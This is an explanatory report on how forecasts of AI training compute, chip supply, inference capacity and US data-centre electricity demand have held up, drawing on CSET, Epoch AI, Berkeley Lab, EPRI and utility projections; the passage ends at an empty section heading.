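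On the trendline, a training run at the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. If US GDP grew by 3% a year from 2019, it would be about $26 trillion in 2026, nearly 58,000 times that cost. Growth of that size takes 15.8 doublings, or four and a half years at 3.4 months per doubling, so the cost of a run would match GDP in mid-2026.

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trendline | What cost about as much |
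|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | Finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP |
| June 2026 | $26 trillion | Everything the United States produces in a year |

These dates assume that the price of compute stays the same. The crossing date would move from June to November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The delay is short because, even at the faster rate, the compute required doubles about seven times in the time its price takes to halve.

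Lohn and Musser also estimated that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year, and that by December 2025 a single training run would need every one of them for three years. The 35 million figure was far too high. Nvidia, the main supplier, made 37% of its revenue from data centres, so they assumed that 37% of its graphics processors went there, even though data-centre chips cost much more than gaming chips. That gave 28 million Nvidia chips a year, but according to a later count, Nvidia shipped 2.64 million to data centres in 2022.

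They had warned that the figure was probably much too high. They were right that it did not need to be precise, because cutting the supply of chips tenfold brings the crossing date forward by only 11 months, to about January 2025.

### How far the runs fell below the line

Lohn and Musser presented the crossing date as proof that the trend had to end, and wrote that it "should be expected to break within two to three years at the latest". They suspected that it had already broken. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days of training compute, compared with 20,000 on the trendline.

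The gap has widened ever since. The estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 in this table come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the resources used in AI. The trendline figures extend Lohn and Musser's line at the same doubling time.

| Model | Released | Compute used (FLOP) | Trendline (FLOP) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 80-fold |
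| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 900-fold |

The training run for xAI's Grok 4 is the largest for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Informal estimates put some 2026 models at around 10²⁷ FLOP, but their developers have not published the numbers.

The trend probably broke when it did because the line was too steep to begin with. AlphaGo Zero, the last point in OpenAI's series, was an outlier, about 50 times above the line that Lohn and Musser used. It was also an unusual run, because DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the network itself. Cost cannot explain the timing, because a run on the trendline in May 2020 would have cost $9.4 million at Lohn and Musser's prices, which OpenAI could easily have paid.

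Lohn and Musser's own summary gives a 600,000-fold increase in training compute between AlexNet and GPT-3. That is 19 doublings in about 92 months, or one every 4.8 months, yet they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling time had continued "more or less uninterrupted" over the same period. Epoch AI found that compute for a larger set of notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022, and it recommends using four- to fivefold a year for the recent trend. For the largest language models, it now puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, which is a doubling every 5.2 months.

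Lengthening the doubling time from 3.4 months to 4.8 makes a large difference over a long extrapolation. If the cost of a training run started at GPT-3's $1.65 million, at Lohn and Musser's prices, and doubled every 4.8 months, it would pass US GDP at about the end of 2029 instead of in June 2026.

Falling prices matter more when growth is slower. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that the cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year and that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures include only the share of the hardware's cost attributed to the run. At that rate, if a run in mid-2025 cost $500 million, the largest in late 2026 would cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. If that growth continued, the cost would pass US GDP in about 2038.

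Slower growth in training compute still reaches most of the same levels, but later. Carey calculated that simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 7 million petaFLOPS-days, using the median of some very uncertain estimates, and that the trend would reach that amount within three and a half years. Training Grok 4, seven years after the forecast, took nearly 6 million petaFLOPS-days.

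### What CSET expected instead of compute

Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing, but much more slowly. They argued that AI progress would have to rely less on compute and more on better algorithms and narrower applications. They advised governments to invest in training and attracting researchers, and not simply to outspend their rivals on computing power.

One of their reasons was that models were becoming too big to manage. A model that does not fit on one chip has to be split across many, which must keep exchanging results. Megatron-Turing, a language model that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in 2021, needed 280 chips to hold one copy. Some experts doubted that developers could divide the work much further. Lohn and Musser also noted that GPT-4 was slow to arrive, and suggested that OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, which writes computer code.

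GPT-4 came out 14 months after Lohn and Musser's report and was trained with about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3. About a year and a half later, xAI was running Colossus, a data centre with about 100,000 chips. Lohn and Musser had shown that compute could not keep growing 11.5-fold a year, but their argument for relying less on compute depended on growth slowing much more than it did, to a rate at which compute no longer made much difference.

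They were partly right about algorithms. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, or about 1.7 a year. A recent estimate for language models is a factor of 3.5 a year, nearly as large as the growth in compute. But developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need a lot of compute. Josh You, who studies AI companies' spending, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the companies were "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments". According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, several times the cost of any single run.

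Grok 4 is the best example supporting CSET's view. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers think xAI lacked its rivals' algorithms.

### Chips and delays up to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the slower trend, fourfold growth a year, could continue until 2030. On that trend the largest training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that such a run would probably be feasible. It identified electricity as the first constraint and chips as the second, and was least certain about the limit set by training data.

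The run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, meaning as much computing power as 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The study expected chipmakers to make enough for one developer to use 100 million of them, although its range was 20 to 400 million. It did not expect a shortage of processors themselves, because the H100s forecast for 2024 would take only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. The difficulty was in two later stages:

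- **Memory.** An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that can feed it data fast enough. Manufacturers had sold nearly all their output until 2026, and were expanding it partly by making less ordinary memory.
- **Packaging.** TSMC has to join the processor and its memory into one unit. This requires complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff.

The study was right about both. Epoch AI identified packaging and HBM, "not logic dies", as the bottlenecks in 2025 in a March 2026 *Data Insights* headline. Supply has still grown quickly. If one developer can use about a quarter of the world's AI chips for a training run, as the study assumed, its forecast implies a world total of nearly 400 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 400 million in early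 2029.

A more distant limit comes from the order in which training happens. A network processes its training text in batches and adjusts itself after each one. Many chips can share a batch, but the next batch has to wait until they finish. Suppose a batch takes a tenth of a second, however many chips work on it:

1. Nine months have room for about 237 million batches.
2. At 60 million tokens a batch (a token is a word or part of one), the network sees 14 quadrillion tokens.
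3. By a common rule of thumb, a network should see about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That is enough text for 700 trillion parameters.
4. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the whole run uses 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI gets the same total using delays measured inside a single server. Signals between servers take longer, so after allowing for this and other uncertainties, Epoch AI puts the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. Even the lower figure is 15 times the compute of the training run expected in 2030. Developers could also raise the limit by training with larger batches, though increases beyond a certain size add little.

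The 2030 run would need hardware costing hundreds of billions of dollars. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months, and projected that the largest in 2030 would cost $200 billion. Carey's ceiling for a single experiment is the same amount, but the machine could be used for more than one run. If it lasted four years and a run took six months, that run would account for $25 billion of the hardware cost.

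### A year longer for every tenfold increase

Even developers who can afford the hardware have to wait for it. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimated the wait at each scale of spending.

| What the developer has to arrange | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
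| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase adds about a year. The wait slows growth only if investors pay for one step at a time, but they probably will, because the returns are uncertain. They can then see what the new models earn before deciding on the next step, and longer steps delay that evidence.

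OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster, or set of linked chips, in about 2030. Epoch AI estimated that lead times would delay this to about 2035. If each tenfold increase added just one year, the date would move only to about 2032, so the 2035 estimate depends heavily on delays accumulating from one round of investment to the next.

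Lead times can be much shorter than the typical one to two years. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. Investors may also commit to the next step before the last one has paid off, and they seem to have done so in 2026. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. The predicted slowdown in spending has therefore not yet begun, at least at the leading companies.

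Plans for data centres show some sign of a slowdown. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which put the largest site at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. At that pace the record would be about 6 million in January 2028, but the largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. A site this big usually takes about two years to build, so a larger one due by then would probably have been under construction already, though the list may have missed it.

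Developers have also been making training runs longer. Epoch AI found that this had provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that it would probably end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months. Chips and algorithms improve during a run, so beyond some length a developer does better to start later with the improved versions.

### Growing faster than the supply

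Leading AI developers are increasing their compute faster than the world is making it, and this may be the most important limit for the next few years.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model runs | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Compute of all AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
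| Capital spending by the largest data-centre owners | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | 21 months |

The figures for the two companies come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which lists its findings up to November 2026. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The last two rows of the table account for the growth in chips sold, since spending 1.7 times as much on chips that provide 1.5 times as much compute per dollar buys about 2.5 times the compute.

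Developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to other AI companies, cloud customers, and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media. If the two companies' compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, a 20% share becomes 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

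After that, developers' compute could grow only as fast as the world total. Epoch AI calculated that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling each year would take it past today's US GDP in about 2032. This extends CSET's argument to the whole industry, with a later crossing date. Epoch AI accepts that such growth might be possible if AI greatly accelerated the economy, but otherwise expects developers' compute to grow more slowly within a few years.

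Growth in supply has already slowed once. The computing power of new AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Growth may have slowed further in the latest figures, but the change is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### A shortage for users

Training competes for chips with inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much inference the world could supply if all of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips ran Kimi K2.6, a large model whose design is public. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million if each request included a very long text, as often happens when AI agents work on software. The paper estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion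 tokens a second.

Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so the ratio of demand to supply was roughly tripling each year. On the highest estimate of demand and the lowest of supply, demand had already overtaken supply by the end of 2025. On the lowest estimate of demand and the highest of supply, supply was still 100 times demand, and demand would overtake it in early 2030. A tenfold error in either figure shifts the crossing date by about two years, compared with 11 months on the old training trend.

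The tenfold growth comes mainly from counts of tokens that Google and other companies had already processed, so the supply of chips must have kept up until then, probably because many requests went to models much smaller than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI expects more ordinary users to move to cheaper models while the price of the best ones rises. Supply for agents has also grown faster than the 3.4-fold in Epoch AI's forecast, rising 4.6-fold in a year according to one of its later findings.

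AI computing power showed signs of shortage in 2026. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI. An interviewer for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* mentioned developers' complaints about usage limits and blocked outside tools. Rising prices and rationing are to be expected when demand reaches the limit of supply, although neither shows how long that limit will last.

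### Borrowed money and dearer memory

The largest data-centre owners are paying for most of this growth. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $156 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026 and were on course to spend $770 billion over the year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

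Once spending has overtaken cash flow, growth of 70% a year depends on lenders and shareholders. They may fund it for years, but they can change their minds much faster than chipmakers can change their plans. A sudden slowdown is therefore more likely than when the companies were paying out of their profits. It is not inevitable, since AI revenue is also growing fast. Anthropic's rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

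Memory has also become more expensive for other buyers. In a personal blog post, Alderson reports that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Manufacturers had been switching production from ordinary memory to HBM, which probably explains part of the rise.

Computer buyers appear to be giving up memory because AI companies will pay more for it. This lets AI grow faster than memory production for a while, but as AI's share rises, there is less left to take from other buyers, and further growth has to come from new factories.

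### Slower compute and later milestones

If compute growth slows, forecasts of what AI will be able to do may also need to change. One widely used forecast is based on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew steadily. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examined how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon trend.

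They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. If A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants, then:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A large β means that new ideas get harder to find as the algorithms improve. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments receive constant shares of the compute, everything then depends on the growth of compute:

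growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, Whitfill and his co-authors infer that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

If compute had been growing fourfold a year and slowed to twofold, it would double once a year instead of twice, and the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month takes about 4.4 doublings, so it would take five years instead of two and a half. More distant milestones would be delayed further because more of the growth needed to reach them would happen at the slower rate.

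Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

They tested the assumption about γ on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used almost the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and tests. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, though less so after correcting for how efficiently they had used their compute. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and they do not call the evidence decisive.

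The forecast's most questionable assumption is that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. Its authors acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and rapidly improve one another without more chips. If AI can replace much of the human work in research, algorithmic progress could speed up just as compute growth slows, and the delays would shrink. An appendix adds human researchers to the model and gets the same result, provided that growth in their number slows along with compute growth, but the number of AI researchers might not follow that pattern.

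Compute, research staff and experience all increased together from 2019 to 2025, so a model that attributes the trend to compute alone fits the past figures about as well as one that attributes it to all three. A few years in which compute growth slowed but growth in research effort did not would help distinguish the two explanations, but spending at the leading companies was still rising three- or fourfold a year in late 2026.

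## AI electricity: forecasts that may outrun power plants

A power plant takes longer to build than the AI data centre that needs its electricity. A large gas-fired plant takes about four years and the average overhead transmission line more than ten, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. American utilities nevertheless forecast that peak demand will grow by 166 GW, or about 20%, between 2025 and 2030. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, attribute roughly 55% of this growth to data centres. Analysts disagree about whether that much demand will appear and whether anyone could supply it.

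### From 2% to almost 5% of US electricity

*New report out today* (Koomey, 2026) summarises a guide for regulators that Koomey wrote with the energy group Gridlab. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. In the United States, their share rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023.

The latest detailed count comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It projects growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would bring the total to about 300 TWh. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centre use worldwide at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. Use at sites specialising in AI rose by 50%.

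Even present use is uncertain, because nobody keeps a complete national list of data centres and how much electricity they consume. Tom's Hardware reports that the market research company Gartner puts American data centres' electricity use in 2026 at about 204 TWh, a third less than Smith and colleagues project.

Figures in gigawatts can also mislead, because they often describe the most a site could draw. According to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026), the grid supplied about 64 GW to American data centres in 2025, including those that mine cryptocurrency. A constant draw of 64 GW would use about 560 TWh in a year, more than twice what Smith and colleagues project for 2025. They estimate that data centres draw on average only about half the power their grid connections can supply, because owners allow for maintenance and keep spare capacity.

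### Why efficiency stopped keeping up

Between 2010 and 2018, efficiency gains almost offset the extra electricity needed for growth in computing, but some of those gains could happen only once. From 2018 to 2024, the average American data centre's total electricity use fell by only about 6% relative to that of its computing equipment, from 1.55 times as much to 1.45. Over the same period, the number of servers in the country nearly doubled, from 16.3 million to 30.9 million. About 4.2 million of the servers in 2024 contained AI chips, which draw far more power than ordinary processors.

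The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But people have moved to more demanding tasks and run many more of them. If simple AI text answers replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Generating a video, or having an AI agent carry out a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

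Total US electricity use grew by only 0.3% a year from 2005 to 2023, then by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, according to Koomey's slides, *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2026). Data centres caused a little over a quarter of the 2024 increase, according to Smith and colleagues' figures.

### Counting chips, projects and requests

Forecasters have three main ways of estimating how much electricity data centres will use in 2030. Smith and colleagues count the chips and servers that manufacturers expect to ship and estimate the power each will draw. The IEA applies much the same method to the whole world (Mytton, 2026, *AI data center energy in 2026*).

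EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) bases its three scenarios on data centre building projects. The lowest assumes that most data centres under construction, and a quarter of those in advanced planning, will be running by 2030, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Utilities mostly base their forecasts on customers' requests for grid connections. The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up those forecasts in its *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025).

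| Forecast for 2030 | Starts with | Result for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, US | Chips and servers | 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 |
| IEA, world | Chips and servers | 950 TWh, about 3% of world electricity |
| EPRI, US | Building projects | 9 to 17% of US electricity |
| Utilities, US | Requests for power | About 90 GW more peak demand than in 2025 |

Smith and colleagues' forecast of 649 TWh would be 11.8% of US electricity in 2030. That percentage is based on a second bold forecast, from NERC, the grid reliability body, which implies that all other electricity use will grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030. If other use stayed at its 2024 level, 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total.

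In Smith and colleagues' Berkeley forecast, average power draw rises by about 47 GW between 2025 and 2030, roughly half the 90 GW that utilities expect. Utilities forecast peaks rather than averages, which explains part of the gap, but AI data centres run day and night, so their peaks should not be twice their average use.

### A power plant for every training run

In EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the institute and Epoch AI estimated how much power the largest single training run might need. They divided the growth in compute by growth in the two things that hold power down:

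growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in training time)

The forecast assumed that compute for the largest training runs would keep growing 4.2-fold a year. It also assumed that each year hardware would do 33 to 52% more computing per unit of energy and training runs would get 10 to 20% longer, which spreads the same energy over more days. At the middle of these ranges, power grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year. The largest runs drew about 0.1 GW in early 2025, so on this forecast they would draw 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

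This is faster than the 2.2-fold growth of the past because EPRI and Epoch AI expected training runs to lengthen more slowly, so developers would need more chips at once. They acknowledged that compute might grow more slowly instead, which would keep power closer to the old trend and give the lower end of the range.

The United States has about 1,300 GW of total generating capacity. If power for the largest training run kept growing 2.6-fold a year, one run would need all of it in about 2035, or in 2037 at the older rate. The growth therefore has to slow within about a decade, and cost would probably slow it sooner.

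So far the lower end of the forecast looks more likely. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest planned site that Epoch AI (2026) tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, whose computing equipment could draw about 2.3 GW when the site is complete in 2028. A 16 GW training run would need seven sites of that size.

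Developers can, however, spread a training run across several sites. Google trained some of its Gemini models in data centres in different metropolitan areas, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. This would ease the strain on any one local grid, but the country would still need the same total power. EPRI and Epoch AI did not examine in detail whether utilities could supply it.

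### What AI companies say they want

OpenAI's Stargate programme, which it runs with Oracle and SoftBank, has a target of 10 GW. By spring 2026, its partners had planned about 7 GW at an estimated cost of more than $400 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Epoch AI found 0.3 GW running that April, but expected the total to pass 9 GW by 2029.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has named much larger figures. In September 2025 he wrote that he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He also reportedly told staff that he hoped to have 250 GW by 2033.

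Stargate's 10 GW is less than 1% of US generating capacity, while 250 GW would be 19%. Even 19% understates the share of US electricity OpenAI could use, because many power plants stand idle much of the time. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration expects the country to generate almost 4,390 TWh in 2026, an average of about 500 GW. If OpenAI's 250 GW ran constantly, it would use half of that. However, the 250 GW was an ambition rather than a construction plan, and OpenAI could build some of its sites abroad.

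### Chips, watts, hours and cooling

Smith and colleagues publish enough detail to take their forecast of 649 TWh apart:

1. **Chips.** Manufacturers shipped about 7 million AI chips for American data centres in 2024 and will ship 19 million in 2030.
2. **Servers in use.** AI servers last five years on average, so nearly 19 million of them are running in 2030.
3. **Power and hours.** These servers draw an average of just over 2 kilowatts each, or about 357 TWh over the year. Other servers, storage and network equipment add about 120 TWh.
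4. **Cooling.** Cooling and other overheads add 36%, which brings the total to 649 TWh.

The third step depends on how hard the servers work. For each server:

average power = power when working × utilisation + power when idle × (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a server's computing capacity that is used over the year. Smith and colleagues assume 80% for training but only 20% for inference in 2030, because companies need enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many idle at other times. They assume an idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum power.

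An inference server that draws 10 kilowatts when working and 2 kilowatts when idle averages 3.6 kilowatts if it works 20% of the time (10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8). If it instead works 30% of the time and draws 3 kilowatts when idle, the average rises 42% to 5.1 kilowatts. Smith and colleagues tested this change along with three others.

| Change in assumption | Total in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
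| Inference servers work harder and draw more power when idle | 782 | +21% |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | −11% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 | −9% |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as Google's | 664 | +2% |

The first change has the largest effect, and the evidence about it conflicts. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory and a hardware architect at a chip company supported the 20% figure for idle power. Other industry experts thought it might reach 50% in commercial data centres, where operators keep servers ready to answer quickly. Smith and colleagues' previous study had assumed 40% utilisation for inference. They lowered that figure on experts' advice, but had no measurements to confirm either number.

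The number of chips may matter more than the table suggests, because the table tests only a 15% change, while recent market forecasts have cut expected shipments for 2030 by as much as half. If 15% fewer chips would cut electricity use by 71 TWh, half as many would cut it by about 237 TWh, far more than any other change tested. That estimate overstates the effect of the market revisions, since manufacturers now plan fewer but larger chips that each draw more power. Still, the IEA used a similar method in early 2025 and forecast only about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030. Smith and colleagues see the gap as a sign of how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about shipments.

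### One data centre, several requests

A company planning one data centre may ask several utilities for power and then build wherever it gets the best terms. If each utility counts the request, the same data centre appears in several forecasts. Koomey argues that utilities and technology companies also have reasons to exaggerate. Utilities earn money from extra sales and investment, and technology companies want to be sure of a connection in case they need one. James Burke, the chief executive of the power company Vistra, thinks requests may be three to five times what gets built. The consultancy London Economics International (2025) also found that the way developers do business leads to forecasts that are too high.

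Many requests for power involve little commitment. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* reports that in May 2026, the possible large customers on Georgia Power's list represented more than 68 GW of demand for 2032, about four times the highest demand its system had ever served. More than 60 GW of this came from early-stage projects without binding contracts.

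Chip supply is a useful check on these forecasts, because a data centre without chips needs hardly any power. Slides published by NASEO compare the utilities' 90 GW of data-centre growth with two other estimates of only 60 to 65 GW, one of them calculated from chip shipments. Construction is also behind schedule. According to a JP Morgan analysis from May 2026, cited by RMI, builders had not yet started on more than 60% of the capacity due in 2027.

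Koomey also expects smaller models, specialised chips and less precise arithmetic to reduce the energy AI needs. This part of his argument is weaker, because electricity use has risen despite enormous gains in efficiency. He is more cautious about it too, and says nobody knows how much electricity AI will use even a few years from now.

Nvidia paid for an earlier guide that Koomey co-wrote, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), and AMD, Amazon and Microsoft have funded his other work on data centres. This funding could bias him in either direction, because such companies may want to calm public worry about electricity but also want utilities to build more power plants.

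### Turbines, wires and ballots

Other analysts think the main problem is supply. Wilden (2026) reports in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* that Bank of America expects data-centre demand to exceed utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW through 2030. Rob Gramlich of Grid Strategies told Fortune that after about 25 years of slow growth, utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure".

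The figure most often quoted for the mismatch is doubtful. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, cites the insurance broker Howden's estimate that power to American data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, compared with 2% for the grid. At that rate, data centres' use would have grown 77-fold in 25 years. If they used about 234 TWh in 2025, as Smith and colleagues project, they would have used only 3 TWh in 2000. But the Berkeley researchers who corrected the 1999 claim about the internet found that web servers and large internet companies' mainframes alone used more than twice that much.

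Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Because grid connections are slow, many American developers plan to build their own gas plants, but satellite images show site work or construction at only about a fifth of these projects. A data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% more generating equipment than its demand alone would require, to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in use. Since turbines are scarce, building a plant may be no faster than waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030.

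Electricity prices have also risen near some large clusters of data centres. In a study described by Arshad, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30 to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% increase would add 6 to 10% to the bill if the utility passed it on in full. The IEA points out that where a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs.

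High electricity prices will probably do little to restrain AI companies. Stargate's estimated cost is about $57 billion per gigawatt, or roughly $11 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Using a gigawatt of electricity constantly costs about $0.9 billion a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, so doubling the price would raise the total yearly cost by about 7%. Households and factories are much more likely to cut back, as they did when power became more expensive in the 1970s.

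Local opposition may limit supply sooner than prices limit demand. In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The energy analytics company Orennia estimated afterwards that 191 GW of planned data centres faced new risks, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026).

Forecasts can be too high even when power is scarce. Developers who face longer waits for a grid connection have more reason to apply in several places, so a shortage makes requests grow faster than real demand. A long queue is therefore good evidence of slow connections, but not of how many data centres will eventually need them.

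### Early results

The forecasts for 2030 can't be checked yet, but some of their figures for earlier years can. The 17% growth in 2025 was in line with the IEA's April 2025 projections. The Berkeley laboratory's 2024 study was slightly too high. Actual use in 2024 was at the low end of its range, mainly because manufacturers had shipped fewer AI chips in 2023 and 2024 than the study assumed, as later data showed. S&P Global's June 2025 forecast for that year was too low, since the 64 GW supplied exceeded it.

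Epoch AI and EPRI underestimated how much power AI chips already needed. In August 2025 they assumed about 10 GW worldwide, but five months later Epoch AI estimated about 30 GW for the end of 2025. Part of the difference was growth during the year, and part came from a different method. For the new estimate, Epoch AI added up the maximum power of every chip sold and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. If demand grew from 30 GW at the 2025 paper's rate of 60 to 70% a year, it would pass 100 GW in 2028 instead of 2030.

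Utilities have raised their combined forecast of five-year growth in peak demand each year, from 24 GW in 2022 to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. NERC, by contrast, cut its forecasts eight times in a row between 1977 and 1985. The recent increases are weaker evidence of a consistent error than those cuts, since three increases in a row would happen by chance one time in eight.

Demand has not yet grown as fast as the latest forecast requires. The Energy Information Administration expects electricity generation to grow by 2.7% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027. If peak demand grows at the same pace, it will have to rise by almost 5% a year from 2028 to 2030 to be 20% higher in 2030. Peaks can grow faster than total use, but some grid operators have lowered their forecasts. In January 2026 PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest, cut its forecast peak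 for summer 2027 from about 164 GW to 160 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026).

### Deposits, minimum bills and back-testing

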